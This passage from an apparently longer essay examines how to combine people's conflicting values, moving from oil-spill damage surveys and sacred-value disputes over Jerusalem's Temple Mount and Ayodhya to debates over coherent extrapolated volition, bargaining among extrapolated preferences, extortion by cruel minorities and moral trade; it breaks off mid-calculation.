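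Adding up values can also go wrong when people care about each other, as the economist Paul Milgrom argued. Suppose a spill would cost a fisherman $100, Ruth would pay $30 to spare him the loss, and preventing the spill would cost $120. The two values add up to $130, so prevention seems worthwhile. But paying the fisherman $100 for his loss would cost $20 less than prevention, and Ruth would then have no reason to feel sorry for him. This objection doesn't apply if Ruth is worried about the otters, because money can't compensate them.

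The alternative is to treat Ruth's view as a claim about what people ought to do, as Sagoff treated his students' opposition to a ski resort. Other people could then challenge her factual beliefs, such as how soon the birds will recover. Her income wouldn't matter, but it does when values are added up in dollars, as they are under the Clarke tax. In the Alaska survey, people with higher incomes were willing to pay more.

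American practice is already closer to this view than the language of damages suggests. Governments that collect money for harm to natural resources must spend it on restoring them or, where that isn't possible, on acquiring similar ones. Ruth did not receive a cheque for $30. If the spill had reduced her welfare by $30, a cheque for that amount would have compensated her, but it would have done nothing for the Sound.

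An argument about what matters doesn't show how many escort ships to buy, however, and money spent on them can't also go to hospitals. The Alaska survey is more useful for making that decision than for calculating damages. Interviewers described a plan, stated its price and asked people to vote on it, and 52% said they would accept it at $30. A government deciding whether to protect the Sound has good reason to consider that result, whether or not the plan would make the voters themselves better off. The Coast Guard later introduced a programme very like the one in the survey. When a tanker leaving Valdez had steering trouble, its escort ship pushed it away from the rocks with about 100 feet to spare.

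### People who refuse to name a price

The public owned the Sound's natural resources before the spill, so in theory the right measure of Ruth's loss is what she would accept in return for the oil and not what she would pay to prevent it. Write m for the money she has, w for the most she would pay and c for the least she would accept. Then

v(m − w) + e(clean) = v(m) + e(oiled)

v(m + c) + e(oiled) = v(m) + e(clean).

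Ruth can't pay more than she has, so w has a limit, but c has none. If no amount of money would make up for the oil, no value of c solves the equation, and one person who felt this way would be enough to leave the country without a total. Arrow and colleagues recommended asking what people would pay partly because they expected unrealistically high answers if people were asked how much compensation they would require.

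Some people refuse to name c for a different reason. Carson and colleagues note that people tend to find the question implausible because they don't believe they have a personal right to sell a public resource. Their refusal doesn't mean they value the Sound infinitely, just as a juror's refusal to say what bribe she would take doesn't mean she wants a bigger one.

About 18% of the people in the Alaska survey volunteered that Exxon or the oil industry should pay for the escort ships. They were willing to pay much less than similar people who didn't object. Carson and colleagues estimated that median willingness to pay would have been $37 instead of $30 without these objections. The adjustment makes sense if the objectors had a price in mind that they didn't state. But Lena might vote against the tax because she thinks the polluter should pay, and Omar because he doesn't care about the Sound.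 Their votes count the same, although they disagree completely about the spill. Dropping the objectors isn't a good solution either. Arrow and colleagues warned that discarding too many difficult answers could leave only people with an unusual interest in the subject.

For some people the Sound may be a sacred value, one they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Recording their answer as zero badly misrepresents their view. Recording it as infinite would also be wrong, because few of them would close every hospital in Alaska to pay for a third escort ship.

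## Jerusalem's holy sites: values people refuse to trade

Jerusalem's Old City contains a walled esplanade of about 144,000 square metres that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call Haram al-Sharif or Al-Aqsa. It is the holiest place in Judaism, and the First and Second Temples stood there in antiquity. It is also the third holiest place in Islam, after Mecca and Medina, and is home to the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock.

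Some Jews would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple, and Muslims everywhere would mourn if anyone destroyed Al-Aqsa to make way for it. Like Ruth's wish for a clean Sound, these are world-directed values, since many of the people who hold them will never see Jerusalem. (Many observant Jews pray for the Temple every day but leave its rebuilding to the Messiah, so they don't want anybody to start work.)

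Israel captured the Old City in 1967 and kept responsibility for security at the site, while the Waqf, an Islamic foundation based in Jordan, continued to run the site's religious affairs. Under the understanding that followed, Muslims may pray there, and non-Muslims may visit but not pray (World Israel News, *A first*, 2026). Jews pray at the Western Wall, just below.

Leading rabbis eased the conflict by telling Jews to keep off the Mount, in case they stepped where only the high priest may go. Infobae's *Ben Gvir y otros políticos ultras irrumpen en Al Aqsa para rezar* (2026) gives Jewish law as the reason Jews enter only as visitors. Jews who accepted the ban were following a rule about their own conduct, and their staying away was also what Muslims wanted. The conflict has grown as a growing number of religious Jews have rejected the ban.

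Police used to remove or detain Jews they caught praying. They have been more lenient since 2022, when Itamar Ben Gvir, who favours Jewish prayer at the site, became the minister in charge of them. In January 2026 they let Jewish visitors carry printed prayers for the first time (i24NEWS's *Historic shift at Temple Mount as Jewish worshippers allowed printed prayers*). In February the authorities added an hour to Jewish visiting times during Ramadan, also for the first time (JNS's *Israeli minister prays at Temple Mount*). In July Ben Gvir said Jews there were "feeling like they're the owners of the place" (Khaleej Times' *Israel's Ben-Gvir visits Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque compound, draws condemnation*, 2026). In August a few men brought full prayer books, in what one campaigner called an experiment.

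By the end of October police were letting Jews pray, sing and bow down, without a cabinet decision or a vote in parliament, as Sivan Tahel (2026) reported in Hebrew in *"We Are the Sovereign, on the Temple Mount Too"*. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, denies that the status quo has changed. Jews may still visit only from Sunday to Thursday and may not bring prayer shawls. Ben Gvir wants the site opened to them on Saturdays, but police advised against this in November, according to ynet's *After the Series of Concessions on the Temple Mount*.

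Jordan and the Palestinian Authority call the visits a violation of the status quo, while Israeli officials defend them as religious freedom, according to i24NEWS's *Thousands of Jews visit Temple Mount for Tisha B'Av* (2026). The Irish Times' *Israeli security minister joins Jewish extremists storming Jerusalem's al-Aqsa mosque* (2026) reports that Hamas has said Israeli violations at the site provoked its October 2023 attack. Whether or not that was the real motive, Hamas expected the claim to win it support.

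### Why holy places are hard to divide

The political scientist Ron Hassner thinks that giving each religion half of an important holy place, such as the esplanade, can't work. In *War on Sacred Grounds* (2025), an updated edition of a 2009 book, he argues that believers see such a place as a single whole that loses its value if anyone divides it. They also see its boundaries as fixed and believe that no other place could replace it, so they can't move the site of the Temple to the next hill the way a city can move a sculpture to a different square.

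Believers also care about what other people do there. In *What Is Sacred Space*, a chapter of the book, Hassner includes his photograph of a stone medicine wheel in Wyoming where Native Americans worship. They had tied prayer offerings to the ropes around it, and a Christian visitor had put a Bible inside the circle. The Bible took up hardly any room, but Hassner calls the act provocative.

The Indian town of Ayodhya is another of Hassner's cases. In 1992 a Hindu crowd tore down a mosque that they believed stood on the birthplace of the god Rama. In 2010 a court divided the land among three claimants, two Hindu and one Muslim. None had asked for a division, and all three appealed.

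Negotiators have tried to divide authority over the Jerusalem site rather than the land itself. Proposals at the Camp David summit in July 2000 included assigning sovereignty to God and having the two sides share the management. Breger (2021) suggests separating sovereignty into "baskets", such as access, prayer and security, which different bodies could control. The 1967 arrangement already divides some control in this way, but Breger adds that many Jews and Arabs still feel they have to show who is in charge.

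Hassner writes on his web page *holy places* that "coexistence is only possible where it matters the least", at small folk shrines. Jews and Muslims share the Tomb of the Patriarchs in Hebron, which matters a great deal to both, but soldiers have to guard the arrangement, so it is a poor example of coexistence. Israel divided the building after a Jewish settler murdered 29 Muslims at prayer there in 1994. Each side has its own part, and has the whole building to itself on ten days a year.

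Something similar may be happening in Jerusalem. The researcher Eran Tzidkiyahu told Tahel that the site is already being divided in practice, by time and by area. He warned that people in East Jerusalem, Jordan and the wider Arab world see each small change as part of a single process. An Israeli official might see an extra hour of visits as a modest compromise, but it will alarm a Muslim who expects a synagogue to come next.

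The political scientist Stacie Goddard doubts that territory is indivisible by nature. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006) she argues that indivisibility depends on how leaders justify their claims. Leaders choose arguments that will help them bargain, but some commit them to positions they can't later abandon. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes her as calling indivisibility "a contingent outcome". In an example from Breger, two rabbis in 2010 urged Jews to visit the Mount regularly, asking why negotiators should otherwise treat it as "sacred and non-negotiable".

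The rabbis' appeal supports Goddard's view, but it would have been pointless if no Jews had already cared about the site. Leaders can also create a belief they can't remove. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis reports a similar reply from another political scientist, Monica Toft, who sees little practical difference between something that can't be divided and something people have made indivisible.

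Sosis is more hopeful about large territories, because believers' idea of a sacred land often doesn't match the actual place. Israeli governments had proclaimed since 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, but in 2005 Israel dismantled its settlements there. Sosis doesn't extend this optimism to sacred spaces with clear boundaries, such as the Temple Mount.

### Taboo trade-offs

If two people can't divide something they both want, one can sometimes pay the other to give it up. But people also have what the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca in 1997 called "protected values", which they refuse to trade off against other values, especially money. Baron and Spranca thought these values come from rules about what a person may do, such as a rule against destroying a species. Someone following such a rule may think destroying one species is as wrong as destroying several,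 and may care more about not taking part than about how many survive.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when someone else considers such a trade. They defined a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is forbidden. They called exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary good, such as money, a "taboo trade-off", and choosing between two sacred values a "tragic" trade-off.

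In one of their experiments, a hospital administrator had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned an administrator who kept the money for the hospital. They also thought less of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who did so at once. But when two boys needed a transplant and only one could have it, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide. So people can accept weighing sacred values against each other and still be offended when someone weighs one against money.

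### The 2007 experiments

Most of this research used American students and imaginary cases. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested the idea by surveying people with a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

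All the participants opposed the compromises they read about, but only some treated the issue as sacred and rejected any trade, however much their people would gain. Ginges and colleagues called these people "moral absolutists". Among the settlers, 46% said that Jews may never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. About 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

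Each group took part in two experiments. A random third of the participants read a basic deal, which the researchers called "taboo". Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Every deal would have created a Jewish state and a Palestinian one.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
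| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
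| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
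| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to change nothing material. In the deal about East Jerusalem, for example, the Palestinians were getting the West Bank anyway, so Israel would give up only its claim that it had a right to that land.

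Ginges and colleagues then measured anger and disgust at the deal and support for violent opposition to it. The added benefit reduced both among settlers and students who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists, including those who were refugees.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists, reducing anger and disgust in all three groups. Ginges and colleagues measured the change in the most extreme reactions as a change in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

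| Absolutists | Extreme reaction | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Intense anger and disgust at the deal | 0.518 |
| Settlers | Intense support for a violent response | 0.25 |
| Refugees | Joy on hearing of a suicide attack | 0.519 |

If 20% of a group would have reacted in the extreme way to the basic deal, these figures imply that the share would fall to about 11% among students and refugees and about 6% among settlers. The evidence on violence was less complete than the evidence on anger. The researchers reported that average support for violence fell among settlers and refugees but not among students, and the result for settlers was of borderline statistical significance.

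### Why money can make an offer worse

The offer of a billion dollars a year made absolutists angrier. If they simply valued Jerusalem infinitely, as someone who would accept no sum for the oil in Prince William Sound might value the Sound, the money should have made no difference to them. So the offer itself must have offended them, apart from what they would lose by accepting it.

Ginges and colleagues attribute this to a rule against measuring sacred things on the same scale as material ones. The basic deal already requires a Palestinian student to give up East Jerusalem. Adding $1,000 a year for each family implies that he might consider the money a fair price for it. A stranger who offers parents money for their child insults them in much the same way, and a higher offer is no less insulting.

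A symbolic concession doesn't suggest this. If Israel gives up a right that it regards as sacred, both sides lose something sacred, and the trade looks more like a tragic one than a taboo one. The concession also shows respect, because Israelis who recognise the right of return have to stop treating the refugees' claim as worthless, even if they don't let anyone return.

A more pragmatic explanation is that people take a symbolic concession as a sign that the other side will keep its word. Ginges and colleagues tested this by asking whether people thought the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully. People were less angry when the deal included symbolic concessions, but the concessions didn't seem to make them more confident that it would succeed peacefully.

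The researchers quote two men who said similar things in 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", they could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Each wanted the other side to concede first, and Hamad was offering only to start negotiating.

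### Are the refusals sincere?

Many people who say they would never trade a value do so under some conditions. Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people who claimed to have protected values often gave way when the probability or the amount of harm was small compared with the benefit. Asking them to think of counterexamples also weakened their refusals. A parent may say that no money could justify risking a child's life, and then drive the child to the cinema to save the cost of a babysitter. Perhaps people who say "never" haven't thought of the cases in which they would make the trade.

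This is a good reason not to treat every refusal as absolute. It is weaker evidence about Jerusalem, because no deal would involve just a tiny probability of Palestinians losing the city. The deals in 2007 involved certain and very large losses. Baron and Leshner's result might apply better to smaller changes, such as an extra visiting hour, provided neither side saw them as steps towards something bigger.

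The payments may also have been too small. A billion dollars a year, shared among about seven million Israelis, is roughly $140 each. A settler who was insulted by that might have considered $100,000. Still, similar sums reduced opposition among people who didn't see the issue as sacred, and one of the deals offered to settlers included a large benefit, an end to war and terrorism.

People might also refuse in order to get a better deal. A seller may say a house isn't for sale in the hope of a higher bid, and the two rabbis openly wanted negotiators to see the Temple Mount as non-negotiable. But someone holding out for more money should be pleased by a higher offer, or at least no angrier. The absolutists' disgust suggests that most of them weren't bargaining, though some may have wanted to send a message to whoever read the survey. Leaders have more reason than students to exaggerate, so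 Hamad's and Ben Israel's remarks are weaker evidence.

The deals were also hypothetical, so respondents never had to act on their answers. They may have overstated how fiercely they would resist a peace agreement, just as people overstate what they would give to a good cause. Sosis observes that most people who talk of martyrdom for their land don't act accordingly. Many of the settlers whom Israel removed from Gaza in 2005 had sworn never to leave, but they didn't put up the armed resistance that some Israelis had feared. Still, a leader who wants to sign an agreement has to worry about voters' anger even if it doesn't turn violent.

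Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reported that material offers could backfire among Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, even over some issues that had no religious meaning at first, such as Iran's right to a nuclear capability. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) found that only a small minority of Iranians treated the nuclear programme as sacred, but offers of money made that minority angrier about giving it up. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and compared their answers with those of their followers.

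Atran, Ginges and Douglas Medin, who all worked on the 2007 experiments, also took part in much of this research, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. The 2025 review *What Sustains Wars* draws on field and brain studies of committed fighters and warns that programmes to buy off would-be extremists could well backfire. It also accepts that a good deal of ordinary calculation may be involved.

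Arguments about costs can still change some minds. According to *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a 2021 study, a warning that the conflict threatened Israel's democracy could shift the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. That may be because they also care deeply about democracy, so they were comparing two important values rather than putting a price on one.

### Sacred rules about one's own life

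Suppose Lena's religion forbids pork, and she wouldn't eat it for a million dollars. Her refusal is as firm as any settler's, but it causes no trouble when the friends order pizza, because she can have olives while Tomas has ham. Her friends don't need her to eat pork, so it doesn't matter that they couldn't pay her to do it. Free choice works equally well for most religious rules about dress. A school that bans headscarves may start a bitter conflict, but it can usually end it by letting pupils wear what they like.

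The deference rule is especially valuable to people like Lena. If Ines has to eat mushrooms instead of pineapple, she loses a few points of satisfaction. Making Lena eat pork forces her to do what she believes God has forbidden, and no apology or extra dessert will make up for it.

But Lena might also believe that nobody in her town should drive on the Sabbath. Even if she holds this belief for the same religious reasons and just as firmly, letting each person choose won't satisfy it, because it is an external preference. So whether free choice can settle a dispute over a sacred value depends on what the value is about, not just on whether it is sacred.

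People can disagree about which kind of value they are dealing with. A Jewish man who prays quietly on the Temple Mount may say he is practising his own religion and taking nothing from anyone. Many Muslims regard the whole esplanade as a mosque, and may say he is changing what kind of place it is. Prude and Lewd disagreed similarly about whether reading a novel was private, but Lewd could have read his book elsewhere, while this worshipper accepts no substitute for the Temple Mount.

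When people can't choose separately, they can often agree on compensation for the losing side, as the five users of the plaza could have done. But if the losing side considers what it lost sacred, offering payment may make the conflict worse. A coin toss is no easier to accept, since it would mean deciding the fate of Al-Aqsa the way people might choose between tennis and a film.

In 2019 India's Supreme Court gave the whole disputed site at Ayodhya to the Hindus and ordered the authorities to give Muslims five acres elsewhere for a new mosque. The official Muslim claimant, a board that manages religious property, accepted the land. But a leading Muslim organisation rejected the land, saying nobody could exchange a mosque for anything. An apology might have offended the organisation less than the land did, but Hindus and Muslims would still have wanted the same site.

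## Coherent extrapolated volition: dividing a future among people who disagree

More resources or better information would help with many conflicts, though five acres elsewhere did not end the dispute at Ayodhya. If courthouses cost nothing, Chattanooga could have one in every style, and a parent who learned that vaccines don't cause autism might stop refusing them. A superintelligent AI carrying out humanity's CEV would have far more resources and information. It would consult the people that Ines, Tomas and Ruth would become if they knew more and had thought for longer, and it might have galaxies to divide. Any remaining conflict among them could not be due to a lack of information or resources.

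### How the 2004 proposal treats disagreement

In Yudkowsky's 2004 text, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere". Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they feel more strongly or have more settled reasons. It falls as more people actively disagree. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

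The AI needs the most agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures, and the least to rule such a range out. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. He thinks that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

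These rules protect people who want to be left alone, but they help Ruth only in some cases. She needs few allies if she wants the AI to prevent one particular atrocity, but a great many if she wants no animal to suffer anywhere, because that would rule out a very large share of the futures people might choose.

Yudkowsky began to doubt the rules before finishing the text. He worried that if every change required a compromise, people could never agree to replace the rule of compromise itself. So he came to see the rules as features that a good future might have, and wanted them in the AI's first instructions only if they didn't hinder improvements to those instructions. A strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the whole process. That would let humanity correct the programmers' mistakes, but it would also let a large enough majority remove everyone else's protection.

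### A separate world for each person

Yudkowsky also asked why the AI shouldn't grant each individual's wish, which would apply a deference rule to the entire future. He thought such a rule would make sense as the final arrangement but not as the first. People who start by deciding together can later agree to give each person sole control of a share, but if they start with separate shares, nobody can revise how the programmers divided the future.

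The programmers would also have to define who counts as an individual, and get it right at the first attempt, whereas Ines, Tomas and Ruth could see who was choosing by looking round the table. Yudkowsky gave the example of a six-month-old baby whose parents want it to grow into an adult. The baby has no such wish, and an AI that extrapolated only what was in the baby's mind might turn it into something very strange. He suspected that 95% of people would want to step in, and he preferred a process that let them. He also wanted humanity to be able to decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

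The October 2024 proposal *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier* would give each person a separate utopia. One reader commented that these utopias could all be virtual, because simulated worlds are less constrained by the laws of physics. The reader also doubted that anyone would choose to spend long periods with ordinary humans when they could have companions made to order.

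A simulation would suit somebody who wants only pleasant experiences. But Tomas wanted to spend the afternoon with Ines, and a replica that always prefers the cinema isn't Ines. Ruth would refuse a simulation of a clean Prince William Sound for the same reason she would refuse forged photographs of it.

### A minority that cares more

Yudkowsky later argued on Arbital that people who care strongly about animals wouldn't need to seize control of a CEV to protect them. He relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates negotiate and vote, and a delegate who cares strongly about one decision can use most of its influence there. Bostrom had proposed the model for choosing between moral theories, but in a CEV the delegates would represent people. According to a 2012 post that crazy88 co-wrote on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, Nick Tarleton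 had suggested a similar approach in 2010, in which the AI would extrapolate each person separately and then let the extrapolated people negotiate.

Suppose 95 people in 100 would each gain 1 point if farmers could keep raising animals in misery, and the other 5 would each lose 50. The majority would win a vote, even though it would gain only 95 points in total and the minority would lose 250. In a parliament, the five could try to win the others over by offering each of them something worth more than a point, such as a larger share of some distant galaxy. Yudkowsky thinks few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply whatever else they wanted, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

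He may well be right about bacon. If an AI could make it without a pig, and it tasted the same, Ines would lose nothing by switching. But whenever the majority wants something in return, the minority has to give up part of its own share of influence. Arbital defends this as fair, because the programmers have no particular reason to favour a vegan's views over anyone else's. Someone who regards pigs as moral patients may still find it unjust that a pig's safety should depend on how much influence its defenders can give up.

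A determined minority can also lose if the majority has enough to gain. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would want to own artificial people as slaves, and would enjoy it so much that the remaining 10% couldn't outbid them. As a safeguard, it suggests extrapolating the wishes of everyone who contributed to building the AI, and letting them approve or reject the plan. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject the second plan too, the AI shuts down.

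This safeguard gives a small group a veto over everyone's future, and it protects the artificial people only if that group objects to slavery. Arbital defends the safeguard by arguing that fairness can't require people to run a machine they would regret having built. That seems reasonable, though the 90% might say the same about a machine that gave the contributors a veto.

The commenter who doubted that abundance would remove most conflict also doubts there is an obvious way to divide influence. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, a rich person might want people weighted by their existing influence, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of AI researchers, investors and regulators, who would have less reason to cooperate.

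The same commenter argues that values about the world almost always compete, since "realizing any of them demands some resources". *CEV: a utilitarian critique* gives the examples of people who want to spread life throughout the universe regardless of suffering and people who want to preserve nature free from human interference. Suppose Lena wants as many planets as possible left wild, and Omar wants as many as possible full of cities. An equal split of 10 planets leaves each of them 5 short of what they want, and an equal split of 10,000 leaves each 5,000 short. Both get far more from the larger split, but neither reaches a point at which more planets stop mattering.

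### How 1% could extort everyone else

In the version of the parliament that Arbital had adopted, delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote should they fail to agree, so each has an equal chance of dictating the outcome. The lottery protects minorities, because a 51% majority certain to win would have no reason to offer the other 49% anything. But *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) showed that the lottery also gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

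Let an empty future be worth 0 to an ordinary person, heaven 1 and hell −100. Suppose that 99% of people want heaven for everyone, and 1% want hell for everyone but themselves. They want it sincerely and aren't just saying so to get a better deal. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than an empty future. The 99% would therefore do better to hand over every galaxy in return for a promise not to create hell, even if they got nothing else.

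More generally, let p be the share of people who want hell for the others, and let hell be h times as bad as heaven is good. The others would rather give up everything than face the lottery if

(1 − p) − ph < 0, or h > (1 − p)/p.

If 1% of people are cruel (p = 1%), the others would give up the chance of heaven to avoid the lottery only if hell is more than 99 times as bad as heaven is good. A reader of Cederborg's post gave a small example in which five people, one of them a sadist, face a choice between cake and spanking. The other four would give up the cake to avoid the lottery if being spanked is more than four times as bad as having cake is good.

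In Cederborg's own example, the cruel minority gets even more. A tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else deserves the worst torture the AI can devise, but they would trade a small chance of that for a near-certain lesser punishment. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population and the worst torture is worth −1,000,000 to each victim. The lottery is then worth about −10,000 to each of them, so their delegates should agree to a certain punishment worth −9,000, because that is the best they can do for the people they represent under this parliament's rules.

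In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky conceded that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement a CEV. He had already thought that a CEV was far too difficult a goal for the first superintelligent AI and that it should be given a limited task instead.

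This particular threat would disappear if failing to agree meant an empty future, worth 0 to everyone, because the 99% would never accept less than 0. But if each delegate could cause that empty future by refusing to sign, a selfish person could hold out for most of the galaxies.

Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless the preference reflects concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it. The AI would then ignore a fanatic's wish to torture Tomas, so the fanatic's delegate couldn't use it to bargain. The proposal excludes fewer preferences than a rule against all external preferences would, because a grandfather's wish for his grandchildren to be happy still counts.

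But somebody has to decide which preferences show concern. A fanatic might sincerely believe that a thousand years of torment would save Tomas's soul. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would deal with his fanatics, and few people would call torture a form of concern. Milder cases would be harder to judge, such as Prude's wish to keep Lewd away from a novel for Lewd's own good.

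Cederborg goes further and argues against launching any AI that does what a group wants, because among billions of people, no individual would have any real control over which preferences about them the AI adopted. One reply is that a CEV would provide this control if the billions wanted every individual to have it, but Tomas could only hope that they did. To guarantee it, the programmers would have to build it in before consulting anyone, and Yudkowsky wanted them to settle as little as possible in advance.

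### Would people still want to hurt each other?

The danger depends partly on how many people would still be cruel if they knew more and had thought for longer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) that very few would. He asked what would happen if one person's extrapolated wishes shaped the whole future, and chose Putin as a hard case.

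Habryka thinks that rulers do many of their worst deeds to stay in power, so a ruler who could never lose power would have no reason to do them. Putin also has friends, and probably people he loves and wants to see flourish. A vengeful ruler might torture an enemy forever, but only a much rarer kind of mind would create trillions of copies of the enemy and torture them all. If the ruler wanted admirers, an AI would design minds for that one purpose, and Habryka doubts that they could suffer. He compares them to the ideal source of meat, which would be a mass of muscle and fat cells without the rest of the cow. He was more than 90% confident in his conclusion about Putin.

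Some replies were much darker. One commenter said plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and want victims as well as admirers. The commenter thought a believer who wanted sinners to burn might still want it after losing their faith, because hell had become part of their picture of a just world. A selfish ruler might also keep only a small court, where everybody lived and died at his whim, instead of filling the galaxies with happy people, and the misery there could outweigh the good. The commenter expected a future under Putin and a superintelligent AI to be worse than human extinction.

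Habryka answered that people whose minds were intact would seldom hold on to false beliefs about anything so important. That answer covers somebody who hates a group because of a lie about it, but not somebody who just enjoys hating. Even then, a fanatic who could edit his own mind might make his hatred permanent before he found out that it rested on a mistake. Nobody has ever extrapolated a person's volition, so both sides are relying on general impressions of human nature.

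Even if Habryka is right about nearly everyone, that doesn't answer Cederborg's argument. One cruel person in 100 is enough to cause the trouble in the lottery if hell is bad enough. If one person in ten were cruel, hell would need to be only nine times as bad as heaven is good. Habryka's view is more reassuring about a process in which 99 people who oppose torture can block the hundredth.

### Moral trade

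People who don't want to hurt each other may still want very different futures. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that more knowledge would lead them to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whichever way each went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

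Most people now agree that health and wealth are valuable, partly because they help with almost any other aim. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that agreement to weaken once people have as much of both as they can use. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want to create minds that are always blissful and want almost nothing, while someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want would see much less value in such minds.

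People who disagree can still trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill call an exchange a "moral trade" when at least one side makes it to improve the world. In their example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Annie stops dropping litter and Bob starts recycling, both think the world is better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives a larger example. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to control the first advanced AI, and each has an even chance of winning. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

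They could agree instead to remove 60% of the suffering animals, beginning with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species, and perhaps add lifelike robots that feel no pain. If each side considers this compromise 60% as good as victory, each gets 60 for certain, 10 more than it could expect from the race.

Dividing the future works because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first. Tomasik describes an exception, someone for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, half of it would make a brain worth M²/4, but an even chance of getting all of it has an expected value of M²/2, so this person would rather fight than split it. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

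He also warns that these bargains favour the strong. If the ecologists had a 90% chance of winning the race, they would want a deal worth at least 90 to them, however good the welfarists' arguments were. A coin toss over tennis gives Ines and Tomas equal chances, but in a trade each side's share depends on what it could get without trading.

### When the same resources can serve two views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call two moral views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Suppose there is space for 100 new beings. Tomas cares only about how blissful they are, and Ruth cares only about how wise they are. If they split the space equally, they get 50 beings who are blissful but not wise and 50 who are wise but not blissful, so Tomas and Ruth each score 50 out of 100. If they instead create 100 beings who are each 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible,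 they each score 90.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with similar values may gain the least from such solutions. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about spiritual worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie could agree to worship in ways that spare Claudia's forests, and neither would have to give up much. She has much less to offer Bob, because no single act of worship can honour both gods in the way Annie and Bob each want.

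Trade is also less promising when each side always wants more resources and has one best use for them, as Lena does with wild planets and Omar does with cities. They might agree to build cities with large parks, but if Lena wants no people on her planets, a park is worth almost nothing to her.

Trade also makes threats possible. Suppose Tomas doesn't care about animals and knows that Ruth does. He could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless she gave him some of her resources. Whether or not she gave in, Ruth would probably think the world would have been better without him. In a parliament, her strong feelings help her protect animals, but they also make her easier to blackmail.

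A threat that someone carries out could do great damage even if it used few resources. Suppose 99% of all resources go to making heaven, 1% go to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on heaven does good. The total is

0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

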